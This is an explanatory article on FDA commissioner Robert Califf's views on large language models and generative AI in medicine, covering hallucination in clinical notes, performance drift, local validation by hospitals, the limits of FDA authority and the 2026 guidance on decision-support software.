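# Robert Califf on large language models and generative AI in clinical care

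## Who Robert Califf is and how he came to speak about language models

Robert Califf is an American cardiologist and clinical trialist who has twice led the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees the safety of drugs, medical devices and food. During his second term, from February 2022 to January 2025, ChatGPT and other large language models (LLMs) were released. These are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that produce text in reply to a prompt. Califf expects a great deal from them in medicine, but he also believes that nobody can rule out their errors before doctors start using them, that hospitals cannot yet check them in use, and that the FDA lacks both the reach and the staff to do the checking alone.

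### A career in patient data

Califf has spent most of his career at Duke University in North Carolina. His mentor during his medical training there was Eugene Stead Jr., a cardiologist who chaired the department of medicine and took up computers early. Stead drew him toward collecting and analyzing data on patient outcomes, according to the Duke Clinical Research Institute's *Robert M. Califf Confirmed as Commissioner for the US Food and Drug Administration*. As a medical student in the mid-1970s, Califf worked on one of the first patient databases. Staff recorded data on people having cardiovascular procedures during routine care, then followed them for life, according to *Convergence*, a Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) report on a talk he gave in 2026. When he talks about AI, he still returns to what happens to patients afterward and whether anyone is recording it.

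He went on to found the Duke Clinical Research Institute, which runs clinical trials, and led many of its large cardiology trials. In February 2015 he joined the FDA as deputy commissioner for medical products and tobacco. A year later the Senate confirmed him as commissioner by 89 votes to 4, making him the first cardiologist in the post, according to Medtech Insight's *Commissioner Califf*. His first term lasted until January 2017, and he used part of it to work out how the agency could treat electronic health records and administrative databases as evidence.

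Before he had to think about regulating language models, Califf advised Alphabet, Google's parent company, whose business includes building them. From mid-2017 he split his time equally between Duke, where he set up a center for health data science, and Verily Life Sciences, a health-data company owned by Alphabet. Duke Health announced the arrangement in *Former FDA Commissioner Robert Califf Will Head Initiatives at Duke, Verily*. In 2019 he moved to Alphabet as head of medical strategy and senior adviser, and he contributed to policy for both Verily and Google Health, according to a biography published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2022).

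Critics objected to Califf's ties to the drug industry, and the Senate narrowly confirmed his return to the FDA on 15 February 2022, with 50 votes in favor. He was the first person it had confirmed as commissioner twice, according to Scrip's *Dr. Califf Returns To US FDA*. He left office in January 2025 and went back to Duke, where his faculty profile, *Robert M. Califf*, lists him as an instructor in the department of medicine and a member of the institute he founded.

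### What the FDA reviews, and when

The FDA regulates software, including AI, as a medical device only when its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing or treating disease. That covers a program that flags a possible stroke on a brain scan but not one that schedules the scan. Congress has excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including tools for running a health care facility, keeping electronic patient records and encouraging a healthy lifestyle (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). Some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives a clinician information or a recommendation about a patient's care, is also exempt.

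The agency's main chance to reject a product that counts as a device is premarket review, which is stricter for riskier products. Most AI-enabled devices are classed as moderate risk and go through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. High-risk devices need their own clinical evidence. A middle route, called De Novo, is for low- or moderate-risk products that resemble nothing already on sale.

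Postmarket monitoring means checking a product's safety and performance once people are using it. Manufacturers must report adverse events, and a substantial change to a device generally requires a new submission. Since 2022 the law has also let them file a plan for certain changes in advance and then make those changes without a new submission. But the system as a whole is based on judging a device once and assuming it will stay much the same, which suits a hip implant better than software. An AI tool's performance can drift, or change over time, as the tool, the patients or the data change.

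The FDA had nonetheless authorized almost 1,000 AI-enabled devices when Califf discussed the subject in 2024. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports 950 for one update of the agency's public list in *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*. By July 2025 the list held 1,247, according to the FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The latest figure, from September 2026, is 1,614, which the physician Bertalan Mesko reports in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Of these, 1,230 are radiology devices and 1,553 came through the 510(k) route.

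None of them, Mesko adds, uses generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other content. The Congressional Research Service similarly concluded in June 2026 that the FDA "does not appear" to have authorized a device that uses it. These conclusions are uncertain because analysts have to work from public summaries. On its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* page, the FDA still asks manufacturers to state in those summaries whether a product contains a language model, so that it can mark such products in future. The nearest thing to an exception is a patient app from the company RecovryAI. The agency gave the app "breakthrough" status in March 2026, which offers the manufacturer closer contact with reviewers but does not permit sale.

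The long list is therefore a record of experience with an older kind of AI. A doctor who consults a language model today is using something the FDA has not authorized as a device.

### Why a language model is a different thing to test

The AI that the agency knows well is predictive. It takes a defined input, such as a scan or a set of blood results, and returns a score or a category. Such a tool can be wrong in only a few ways, and testers can count the errors. For example, they run it on a thousand scans with known diagnoses and report how many tumors it missed and how many healthy people it flagged.

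A language model replies to nearly any question in sentences. It builds the reply a fragment at a time, picking each fragment according to how probable it is given the text so far. The same question may get differently worded replies, and nobody can list every possible reply in advance and mark each one right or wrong. When the FDA asked for public comment in August 2026 on how to regulate generative AI devices, it acknowledged that they may bring risks that earlier AI devices do not.

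The best known of these is hallucination, which is output that reads as plausible but is false or has no basis in the input. Suppose a doctor uses a language model to draft a visit note from a recording. The patient says she has been tired and thirsty. The draft lists type 2 diabetes among her diagnoses, although neither she nor the doctor mentioned diabetes and no test has shown it. Those words often occur together in medical text, so the error doesn't stand out. If the doctor signs the note without noticing, the next clinician to open the record will find a diagnosis that nobody made, and may treat it.

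### The warning of May 2023

Califf gave his first prominent warning about language models on 8 May 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release, in a keynote speech on digital health. He was speaking at the National Press Club in Washington, at the National Health Council's symposium on patient engagement, which drew more than 150 people from patient groups, industry, universities and government, according to the council's summary, *2023 Science of Patient Engagement Symposium* (2023). Much of the speech was about other topics, such as how the FDA gathers patients' views and how remote measurement could spare trial volunteers a trip to the clinic.

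In *Speech by Robert M. Califf, M.D. to the National Health Council*, Califf (2023) said that patient data were becoming available on a huge scale and in real time, and that language models appeared to be "ushering in the revolution that many of us were hoping for." Later, while listing large questions for the symposium to take up, he warned that without being "nimble" in both using and regulating the models, "we'll be swept up quickly by something that we hardly understand." He then described their benefits and called their regulation "critical to our future."

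Two other items on his list concerned language models. One was algorithmic bias, where he talked mostly about drift. He said that algorithms, including language models, evolve after people put them into practice. An accurate one is unlikely to stay accurate, he said, so someone has to keep measuring it, and he asked the audience how to get that done. This wording is loose because a model in use does not necessarily change by itself. Its developer may replace it with a new version, or the patients may change while the model stays the same. Accuracy can suffer either way, so his case for measurement still holds. He later developed it into a call for "local recurrent validation," the repeated testing of a tool in the place where clinicians use it.

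The other item was misinformation. Califf said that many Americans die or fall seriously ill each year because false or misleading information led them to bad choices, and that language models now give almost everyone the means to produce false narratives. The harm he tied to the models by name in the May 2023 speech was that people might use them to deceive. He did not mention hallucination, and he did not yet discuss the risk of a model's plausible mistake misleading a doctor.

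He also did not explain what nimble regulation would consist of, as Healthcare Dive (2023) pointed out. He said that government agencies lagged behind private industry and needed the resources to catch up, which is more a complaint about capacity than a plan. Two articles emphasized different parts of the speech without misrepresenting it. Medical Economics' *AI could revolutionize health care, but regulation is needed, FDA commissioner says* (2023) put AI's promise first, while The Rheumatologist focused on what might happen to patients if these developments went largely unchecked.

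### What he hopes language models will do

The benefits Califf named in May were practical. A patient could ask a question and get an immediate answer in words suited to her literacy and numeracy. A clinician could talk with the patient "rather than spending all their time cutting, pasting and writing clinic notes."

In September 2023 he extended the second hope to his own agency. In *Remarks by Commissioner Robert M. Califf to the 2023 Global Summit*, a speech to an international meeting of regulators, Califf (2023) compared the paperwork of FDA staff with the documentation that burdens clinicians. He believed language models would give reviewers more time to make and explain decisions, and would help staff without replacing them. He said any such technology should be judged by whether the organization becomes more efficient and does its basic job with better outcomes at lower cost. He called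 the regulation of generative AI itself, as distinct from its use in devices, "an uncharted area" in which agencies like his were not the primary driver. He predicted that medical information and decision support would be the areas to watch.

By February 2024, Califf had broader hopes for generative AI. In *Remarks by Commissioner Robert Califf to the AIRIS Workshop*, Califf (2024) told another gathering of regulators that a key benefit of the technology is its ability to draw new insights from the mass of data that health care and daily life produce. He expected revolutionary gains in nutrition research, where older methods could not handle the number of interacting factors. He also repeated his point about freeing staff from repetitive work, and made it again in *Harnessing the Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, a column for the FDA's website.

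He offered no measurements for any of this in his speeches, such as minutes saved per visit or per review, and by his own standard, saving time would not be enough without better outcomes. The use he praised most warmly, drafting clinic notes, is also awkward for him because an invented diagnosis can slip into a patient's record, and the FDA might never review the software. Software that only handles records or administration may not count as a medical device.

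His main public statements on AI from 2023 to 2026 are these:

- 8 May 2023: keynote speech to the National Health Council's patient engagement symposium in Washington.
- 26 September 2023: remarks to the Global Summit on Regulatory Science.
- 26 February 2024: remarks to the AIRIS workshop, an international meeting on AI and medical products.
- 5 March 2024: *Remarks by FDA Commissioner Robert M. Califf* to the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include companies, hospitals and professional societies.
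- October 2024: an article on the FDA's regulation of AI, with two agency colleagues, in the medical journal *JAMA*.
- 21 April 2026: "Artificial Intelligence to Propel Evidence Generation," in the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology*.
- 2026: a talk on updating regulations, and on AI assistants in regulatory work, at the RAPS Convergence conference in Charlotte, North Carolina.

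## Why he says testing before use is not enough

Califf argues that a model can produce false output and that its performance changes after release. He says only repeated testing where clinicians use the model reveals the change. That testing depends on knowing what later happened to the patients, and he knows of no US health system that can do it. He developed this argument between March 2024 and March 2025 in speeches, interviews and an article in *JAMA*, and some parts of it are stronger than others.

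### False output

Califf has said relatively little about hallucination. His clearest statement is in the *JAMA* article *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), published online in October 2024 and in print the following January. He wrote it with two FDA colleagues, Haider Warraich, an adviser on chronic disease, and Troy Tazbaz, who ran the agency's digital health center. The three warned that language models can have "unforeseen, emergent consequences," because even a tool that only summarizes a doctor's notes may hallucinate or add "diagnoses not discussed in the visit." According to MedTech Dive, which quotes the passage, they did not want to burden clinicians with oversight and preferred better tools for assessing the models in the settings where clinicians will use them. That makes sense, since a doctor who checks every line of a draft loses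 much of the time the draft should save.

He returned to the subject in an interview that *JAMA* published on 22 November 2024. He said hallucination in clinical notes "could be a big problem," according to a summary of the interview, *FDA Chief Calls for 'Shared Accountability' in Healthcare AI Regulation* (2024). He suggested using one language model to check another, though two models may miss the same errors. The topic took up little of the interview. Two days earlier, he had opened the first meeting of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, on generative AI, without mentioning hallucination. Aldo Badano, an FDA laboratory director, called hallucinations "a new kind of error" at that meeting, according to the transcript, FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024). Most of what Califf says about generative AI concerns how it changes after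 release.

False output is still a problem in itself. MDedge describes a doctor named Parikh, whose institution was testing a language model that picked out the highlights of a patient's history. Within a week, he noticed that it kept making the same mistake with his prostate cancer patients. It recorded that the disease had progressed when a blood test for prostate-specific antigen came back slightly raised, which is part of normal variation. Parikh caught the error before it reached the chart because he reviews all his notes after a visit, but a colleague who doesn't might have missed it.

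The model in that case misread a real test result, whereas the *JAMA* article describes diagnoses that nobody discussed. A researcher who counted only invented information as errors would report a lower error rate for the same notes.

Testing before release can't rule such errors out. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model adds a false diagnosis to one note in 2,000. A developer who checks 1,000 notes has about a 61% chance of finding no false diagnosis, and would need to check about 6,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A health system that then used the same model, unchanged, for 200,000 notes a year could expect about 100 false diagnoses. A premarket test can set an upper limit on the error rate, and a bigger test can lower that limit, but no test of this kind can show that the rate is zero.

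### Change after release

Second, Califf argues that the model does change, as he had warned in May 2023. He told the Coalition for Health AI in March 2024 that the drift was often unpredictable and sometimes dangerous. That November he went further in an NPR interview, saying that AI algorithms "are changing every day," according to the transcript, KBIA's *AI has been used in healthcare for decades now* (2024).

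Most of the AI the FDA has authorized does not change after it is cleared. The hundreds of AI products the agency has approved have closed algorithms, "which cannot change," according to Citeline's *US FDA’s Role In Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Development Is ‘Convener,’ Califf Says*. Developers have to lock an algorithm in the configuration that the FDA clears, so it should give the same answer for the same scan in five years as it does today.

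The scans an AI product receives change after it is tested. Nina Kottler, a radiologist who works on clinical AI, told HealthExec (*FDA commissioner urges health systems to strengthen AI quality oversight*, 2024) that accuracy can suffer when a center buys a new scanner, upgrades its software or adopts a different imaging protocol. She said some of these changes may matter more than differences in patients' race and ethnicity. Christoph Wald of the American College of Radiology also said that departments change their scanners and protocols over time, so they have to monitor even a product that worked well at first.

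The measured change in a tool's performance after deployment can be modest. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of research on hospital AI, includes a COVID-19 diagnostic tool that researchers followed for 19 weeks after deployment. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the tool averaged about 0.70 but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 in different parts of that period. Some of that variation may be chance, which is also a reason to keep measuring, since a single measurement could have fallen at either end of the range.

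"Every day" is closer to the truth for language models. A company that sells a note-writing tool often builds it on another company's general model. One of the scientific difficulties Badano listed for the FDA is that a device manufacturer may not control this underlying model, called the foundation model. If its owner replaces it, the tool's output can change even though neither the vendor nor the hospital has changed anything. Hospitals are exposed to this because many rely on outside developers. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 85% of hospitals using generative AI have tools from third-party developers. At a cardiology conference in late 2024, Califf worded the point more carefully than on NPR, saying that "particularly with generative AI, you put it in place and then it changes."

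In the *JAMA* interview, Califf gave the example of an algorithm that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Health systems had adopted it widely, and its performance in practice then diverged from the initial results, according to ReachMD's *FDA Commissioner on the Challenges of Regulating AI in Healthcare* (2024). ReachMD does not name the product, but the example resembles a case described in Medicine@Brown, in which a large health software company overhauled its sepsis algorithm in 2022 after studies found that it missed most cases. Brown's emergency doctors had tried the earlier version without letting it direct care, and eventually dropped it.

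UC San Diego Health's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* offers one reason a sepsis model did badly at several health systems. The model used a doctor's order for intravenous antibiotics as a sign that sepsis was coming. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the prediction adds little.

The model had this flaw from the first day, so drift did not cause it. The example supports Califf's broader point that good early results may not carry over to real patients, but it is a better argument for testing a tool once in each hospital before relying on it than for retesting it every month.

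### Testing where clinicians use the tool

Califf's remedy is to validate AI tools repeatedly where they are used. By February 2025 he wanted this validation to run "as close to continuously as possible," according to MedCity News' *“Precision Med Has Evolved as Badly As I Expected” And Other Takeaways*. He said that without measurement, nobody knows whether a generative tool is getting better or worse.

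He likes to compare monitoring AI tools to intensive care. In the *JAMA* article, he and his colleagues suggested that health systems might have to watch their AI tools as closely as hospital staff watch an intensive-care patient, according to RAPS's *FDA officials outline need for oversight of AI in healthcare, biomedicine*. Staff keep checking such a patient because the results of an examination on arrival may no longer hold a week later. For an algorithm, the equivalent is to keep counting the real cases it catches and the false alarms it raises.

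Monitoring how a traditional product performs in use is mostly the manufacturer's job, under FDA supervision. In March 2024 Califf said it was unclear who would do this for so many changing AI tools. By February 2025 he had decided it should be the health systems, because only the people deploying an algorithm can test it where it is used. The *JAMA* article proposed starting with fields such as cardiology and oncology, where strong evidence already guides decisions, or with low-risk tasks that leave time to examine the output properly, according to a summary by the law firm Knobbe Martens, *FDA provides perspective on goals and challenges for regulation of artificial intelligence*.

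He sometimes overstates the case. He told the advisory committee that excellent premarket results "in no way should assure us of the performance in real life." Taken literally, that would make premarket testing pointless, which he doesn't believe. On NPR he said that he had "never seen a clinical trial I didn't like," and that the key was to make sure algorithms are safe at the beginning and then monitor them.

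The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, also holds that validation before sale is necessary but not sufficient. It proposes inspecting devices after deployment only where there are objective concerns about the consistency of their output. This would cost far less than continuous testing everywhere. But somebody has to notice the inconsistency first, and a hospital that isn't measuring output may miss it.

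### The patients a hospital loses sight of

A hospital can easily count a tool's alerts, but to count the cases the tool missed, it has to learn which of the other patients later became ill. In his March 2024 speech, Califf set two conditions. The first was monitoring the algorithm itself, and the second was complete follow-up of the people to whom a health system applies it, or at least of a valid sample of them. He said US health systems could manage such follow-up only for the length of an acute hospital stay.

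In an invented example, a hospital uses a tool to predict which of 1,000 patients will deteriorate. The tool flags 80 of the 100 who do, so it catches 80%. But 15 of the 20 it misses go to other hospitals for treatment. The first hospital therefore knows of only 85 cases, including the 80 flagged, and wrongly calculates that the tool catches 94%.

Suppose the tool gets worse and flags only 60 of the 100. If three-quarters of the missed patients still go elsewhere, the hospital knows of 70 cases and calculates a rate of 86%. The true rate has fallen by 20 points, but the hospital's figure has fallen by only about 8, a drop its staff might well put down to chance.

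The distortion comes from losing a larger share of the missed patients than of the flagged ones. This is a realistic worry because a hospital tends to keep the patients it is worried about and send the others home. If three-quarters of each group had gone elsewhere, the hospital would know of 20 flagged cases and 5 missed ones, and would still correctly calculate 80%. A valid sample is therefore enough. The hospital could pick 200 of the 1,000 patients at random and trace them all. It would expect to find 20 who had deteriorated, 16 of them flagged. With so few cases, though, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%, so a small hospital would need a long time to detect drift.

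In March 2025, Califf gave Politico (2025) an example involving two New York hospitals. If NYU applies an algorithm to a patient who then dies at Cornell, he said, there is no way to know that the algorithm did the wrong thing. Federal law already lets a doctor obtain an individual patient's record from elsewhere, but there is no way to compile the records of everyone on whom a hospital used the tool. He did not think the obstacle was technological. He had earlier blamed "culture and data hoarding," and recalled that when he wanted to know how well COVID-19 vaccines were working, it was quicker to call Israel, which keeps its health data in one place, than to gather figures from US states.

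Even with full follow-up, a useful alert can look like a false alarm, because a patient whose doctor responds to the alert in time may never deteriorate. He doesn't discuss this problem in these remarks. Telling useful alerts from false alarms requires a comparison group as well as complete records.

Following patients over time is also much more useful for some language-model uses than for others. A reviewer can find out whether a model invented a diagnosis in a visit note by comparing the note with the recording that afternoon, without tracing the patient for a year. A hospital could therefore start checking for hallucinations now, before the country joins up its records. Follow-up is needed to learn whether an error harmed anyone, or whether patients do better because their doctors use the tool. Califf is mostly concerned with these effects on patients, since he worries that health systems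 judge AI by what it earns them.

### Whether any health system can do it

Califf has made his last claim in weaker and stronger forms. In March 2024 he was talking about follow-up, and he made the exception for hospital stays. That October he said he didn't know of a single US health system capable of local recurrent validation, according to MedCity News' *4 Things That Worry FDA Commissioner Robert Califf*. In late 2024 he told HealthExec flatly that there was none, and that "we probably have some bad algorithms out there already." He told the advisory committee that he had "looked far and wide." In the milder wording of the *JAMA* article, neither developers nor clinicians are "fully equipped" for the job. A report described by Stanford Medicine (2025) repeats the stronger form of the claim.

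Califf cites no survey or audit to support this claim in these speeches and interviews. It is his judgment as someone who has run large clinical trials and the FDA, and who has presumably asked many hospitals about it.

UC San Diego Health is at least a partial counterexample, because it tested an algorithm against patients' outcomes. After deploying a sepsis model, it reported 17% fewer deaths from sepsis, or about 50 lives saved a year. However, it called this a best-case scenario and said that health systems often waste a great deal of time and money testing models that turn out to perform poorly. Sepsis also tends to develop and run its course quickly, often within one hospital stay, and Califf had acknowledged that monitoring was possible during a stay.

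Surveys suggest that many hospitals do some checking. Healthcare Dive reports on a study in *Health Affairs* in which 61% of hospitals had tested predictive models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins and those belonging to larger systems were more likely to have done so. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analyzed a national survey from 2024. Among hospitals using predictive AI, the shares that reported each kind of check were:

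| Check | At least some models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

Hospitals reported these figures themselves, usually through the chief information officer, and only about half of the hospitals replied. Of the respondents, 18% didn't know whether their hospital monitored its models. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the same survey in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* and found that 46.7% of hospitals with predictive models did all three checks for most or all of their models, while 32.6% did none of the checks that consistently.

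The survey figures don't refute what Califf said in March 2024, though they would contradict a claim that hospitals simply install AI and forget about it. A hospital could truthfully report that it monitors a tool after launch and still make the mistake in the invented example, getting 94% instead of 80%. The survey did not establish whether hospitals knew what had happened to patients who went elsewhere.

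They also cover only predictive AI, and hospitals have since adopted generative AI quickly. The share with generative AI built into their electronic records rose from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. Including tools outside the record, 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, according to Richwine and colleagues. About 73% used it to write up visits from recordings, and 34% to draft discharge summaries. Richwine and colleagues don't report how many hospitals check what these tools write, but the earlier survey provides some indirect evidence. Everson and colleagues found that 28% of the hospitals that did none of the three checks consistently on their predictive models were already using generative AI in 2024.

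## What the FDA can and cannot regulate

Califf doesn't think the FDA can check AI tools for hospitals that cannot check them properly themselves. Much of the software is outside the agency's legal authority, and he says the FDA could never hire enough people to monitor the rest.

### Three kinds of medical AI

In his November 2024 NPR interview, Califf sorted medical AI by how closely the FDA regulates it. The agency is strictest with algorithms inside high-risk devices such as defibrillators, whose makers typically have to show in clinical studies that the algorithm works. Administrative uses, such as finance, "aren't regulated at all," he said. Between the two is the "vast area" of decision support, where a doctor, a nurse or a member of the public enters information and gets a recommendation. He said regulation there ranges from light, for someone curious about her heart rate during a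 workout, to much heavier, for a heart failure patient who could die if she exercises too hard.

The statute, published on govinfo, excludes more administrative software than billing and scheduling tools. It also excludes software for "population health management" and for predicting from past insurance claims how much care people will use. In *Step 2* of its online guide for developers, the FDA classes software with these purposes as "likely not a device."

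The NPR interviewer asked Califf about an AI product that predicts patients' needs from billing records and wrongly concludes that poorer people need less care, because they received less in the past. Califf replied that the FDA was "hyperaware" of such bias. He didn't add that such a tool might count as administrative, in which case the agency could do nothing about it.

### The decision support exemption

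The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 created the exemption for decision support. A software function is exempt only if it meets all four conditions below. The FDA explains how it interprets them in nonbinding guidance, which it last revised in January 2026. The consultancy Innolitics has transcribed the guidance in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

1. **No images or signals.** The software must not analyze a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test or a pattern from a sensor. A program that reads a CT scan is a device, while one that reads the radiologist's written report may not be. A single blood glucose result is acceptable, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is not.
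2. **Medical information.** The software must display, analyze or print information about a patient, or general medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. **Advice to a professional.** Its purpose must be to support a health care professional, or give her recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. It may inform her judgment but not replace it.
4. **A basis she can review.** She must be able to examine the reasons for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

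The last condition is meant to counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily. The FDA reasons that nobody has time to review the basis for a recommendation in an emergency, so it treats software for urgent decisions as a device. One of its examples is software that detects sepsis from a patient's data and alerts staff. The FDA can therefore, at least in principle, regulate the kind of algorithm Califf used to show how performance can disappoint in practice.

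Congress also let the FDA take back the exemption for a decision support or record-keeping function, and regulate it as a device, if the agency finds that the function is "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences." The FDA must first publish its evidence, allow at least 30 days for comment and issue a final order. The trade publication MM+M therefore somewhat overstated the limits on the FDA in January 2024 when it reported that the agency had no legal authority over AI in tasks such as clinical notes unless Congress changed the law. But the procedure is slow for software that changes often, and it doesn't cover administrative software.

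### A note, a suggestion and a chatbot

A language model that writes visit notes is probably outside the FDA's reach. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains that a tool that only transcribes would likely escape oversight, but that the agency could regulate the same software's diagnostic or treatment suggestions. The law applies to each function separately, so one product can be partly regulated. The boundary is still vague. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA has signaled that it sees help with clinical documentation as administrative, but has not said how it views the full range of such tools.

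A tool's legal status depends on what its maker intends it to do, so a note-writing tool that invents a diagnosis of diabetes does not become a diagnostic device. The false entry could harm the patient as much as a bad diagnostic suggestion would, but the FDA is likely to be interested only in software meant to make such suggestions.

A doctor might enter a patient's symptoms and laboratory results into a model that suggests possible diagnoses. The software doesn't analyze images, and it advises a professional, so the remaining question is whether she can review the basis for its answer. The FDA's examples set a strict standard for this. The agency would regulate a program that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies if the program didn't give the doctor the full study reports and point out those that best matched her patient.

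A language model can cite a guideline, but the citation doesn't prove that the guideline produced the answer. The doctor can still check the suggestion against the guideline, and that may be enough, but the FDA doesn't settle the question. It mentions AI techniques in passing, and Covington points out that it never directly addresses how AI products could meet the conditions or how it will treat medical chatbots for clinicians.

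A chatbot that advises patients does not qualify for the exemption, because it isn't advising a professional. The FDA holds that software functions that give recommendations to patients or caregivers meet the definition of a device. The maker's intent also matters. Aguilar (2026) reported in *OpenAI invites you to upload medical records to ChatGPT* that when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it invited users to upload their medical records but said the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment."

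Two student authors argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that this disclaimer doesn't settle whether ChatGPT Health is a medical device. The FDA can infer a maker's intentions from a product's design and from what the maker knows about its use. They say that OpenAI knows people ask ChatGPT about their health, and that a product without safeguards against seeking a diagnosis is in effect designed to give one. In their view, ChatGPT Health is already a device and the FDA is failing to enforce the law.

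The last step of their argument is open to challenge, because people can misuse almost any general-purpose software to seek a diagnosis. That step is more persuasive for a product built around users' medical records than for an ordinary chatbot. If they are right, Califf's concern about missing legal authority does not fit patient chatbots well, because the FDA would still need staff to bring cases but would not need a new law.

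### The looser rules of January 2026

In September 2025, Califf told an audience in New York that he was "not optimistic" about any change in the "Wild West" of health AI over the next several years, according to Aguilar (2025) in *Fresh data on hospital AI use & Califf dishes on tech*. He predicted that more deregulation would be announced soon.

On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software without first seeking public comment. Califf's successor, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation." The agency reissued the document with a minor correction on 29 January, and its page *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists it as final.

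The change reversed part of Califf's own record. The FDA had issued the stricter version during his second term and defended it in January 2025, the month he left, when it denied a petition against it. The new guidance relaxes some of the same positions, as the National Law Review points out. The main differences are:

| Issue | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Software gives one recommendation instead of a list | A device | The FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met |
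| Software gives a risk score for a disease | A device | The FDA will not enforce the rules for some scores, such as the risk of future heart trouble, but will for a prediction covering the next 24 hours |
| Software supports an urgent decision | A device | Still a device |
| Developer explains how the software works | Detailed disclosure | A summary suited to the user may be enough |

Lawyers and researchers disagree about how much this matters. Covington sees no fundamental shift, because the FDA has kept its reading of the statute and chosen not to enforce parts of it. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, expect many generative tools to reach clinics without the FDA approval they would probably have needed before. For a model that suggests a single diagnosis to a doctor, Goodman and Morgan seem closer to the truth, because the developer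 avoids review whether the law exempts the model or the FDA chooses not to enforce it. The FDA can, however, withdraw its leniency more easily than it could change the law.

There is a good case for lighter rules. Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the senator who now chairs the health committee, argued that it imposed conditions Congress never wrote and held back useful software. A developer whose program found only one appropriate treatment seemingly had to list others as well. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) write in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the old disclosure requirements seemed "virtually impossible to meet." Even Goodman and Morgan, who worry about safety, accept that patients who struggle to see a doctor could soon get better advice at little or no cost.

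Those benefits depend on the tools working, and Gonzalez and Newberger warn that risk scores and suggested diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has validated them properly. Competition could do some of the FDA's job if hospitals bought the most accurate products, but Califf complains that hospitals can't measure accuracy.

### Too few people and no say over cost

Even where the FDA has authority, Califf says it lacks the staff to use it. In January 2024 he said covering AI in clinical practice would require three to four times the agency's existing staff, according to MM+M. *FDA commissioner talks about AI, drug shortages, and rethinking everything* (Southwick, 2024) reported that in October he estimated the agency would have to be two to three times larger to monitor everything in AI. A month later he told NPR the FDA "couldn't possibly hire enough people."

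He didn't show how he arrived at these figures, and they are best read as a way of saying "far too many." They also depend on FDA staff doing the monitoring. If manufacturers had to measure performance and send in the results, the agency would need fewer people, though still more than it had. Califf was worried about paying even for existing work, and said in the same January 2024 talk that rising salaries would force the FDA to do less if its budget stayed flat.

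Califf is also concerned that hospitals may judge AI by its financial return. The FDA judges a product by its benefits and risks to health, and the law bars it from considering cost in individual product decisions. Hospitals buying the same product have to consider their budgets. Califf told the Coalition for Health AI in March 2024 that hospitals were reportedly judging AI by whether it improved their finances. In November, he told the advisory committee that clinicians increasingly described the criteria as "almost purely financial," according to the FDA transcript. He said revenue is much easier to measure than patients' outcomes.

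A hypothetical hospital is choosing between two note-writing tools. One helps it bill for more services, and the other makes fewer errors. The finance department can show the extra revenue within a month. Nobody has counted the errors, and the FDA has reviewed neither product, so the hospital buys the tool that increases billing.

In October 2024 Califf also said he was very worried that health systems were using AI to "segregate patients into those that are profitable and those that are not," and that this seemed to be its biggest use in American health care, but he offered no figures. Aguilar's September 2025 newsletter describes a federal analysis of predictive AI in hospitals that found striking growth in uses such as billing. This supports Califf's view that money drives adoption, but it doesn't show that hospitals are sorting patients by profit.

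A bigger FDA would not solve this problem, because software that ranks patients by profitability could well count as business analytics, which Congress has barred the agency from regulating. Since leaving office, Califf has said that regulators should have a way to examine a drug's value before approving it, according to NCBiotech's *Former FDA Commissioner Califf*. A similar power over AI would cover only the products the FDA reviews.

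### Farms and laboratories

Califf wants the FDA to oversee standards and leave most of the work to others. In January 2024, he said the agency would develop standards with industry and then enact them, and a consortium would monitor the results, according to the Pink Sheet's *Artificial Intelligence Oversight At FDA Will Require Continuous Algorithm Validation, Califf Says*. By March 2025, he wanted health systems to do most of the implementation, as he told Politico.

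Califf's model for regulating health care AI is food safety. He told the advisory committee that the FDA doesn't have inspectors "on every farm every day," yet farms follow its rules and produce safe food, though not perfectly. He wanted "something similar" for AI. In September 2025 he returned to the comparison and called for guiding principles that would allow "self-regulation" by health systems accountable for their patients.

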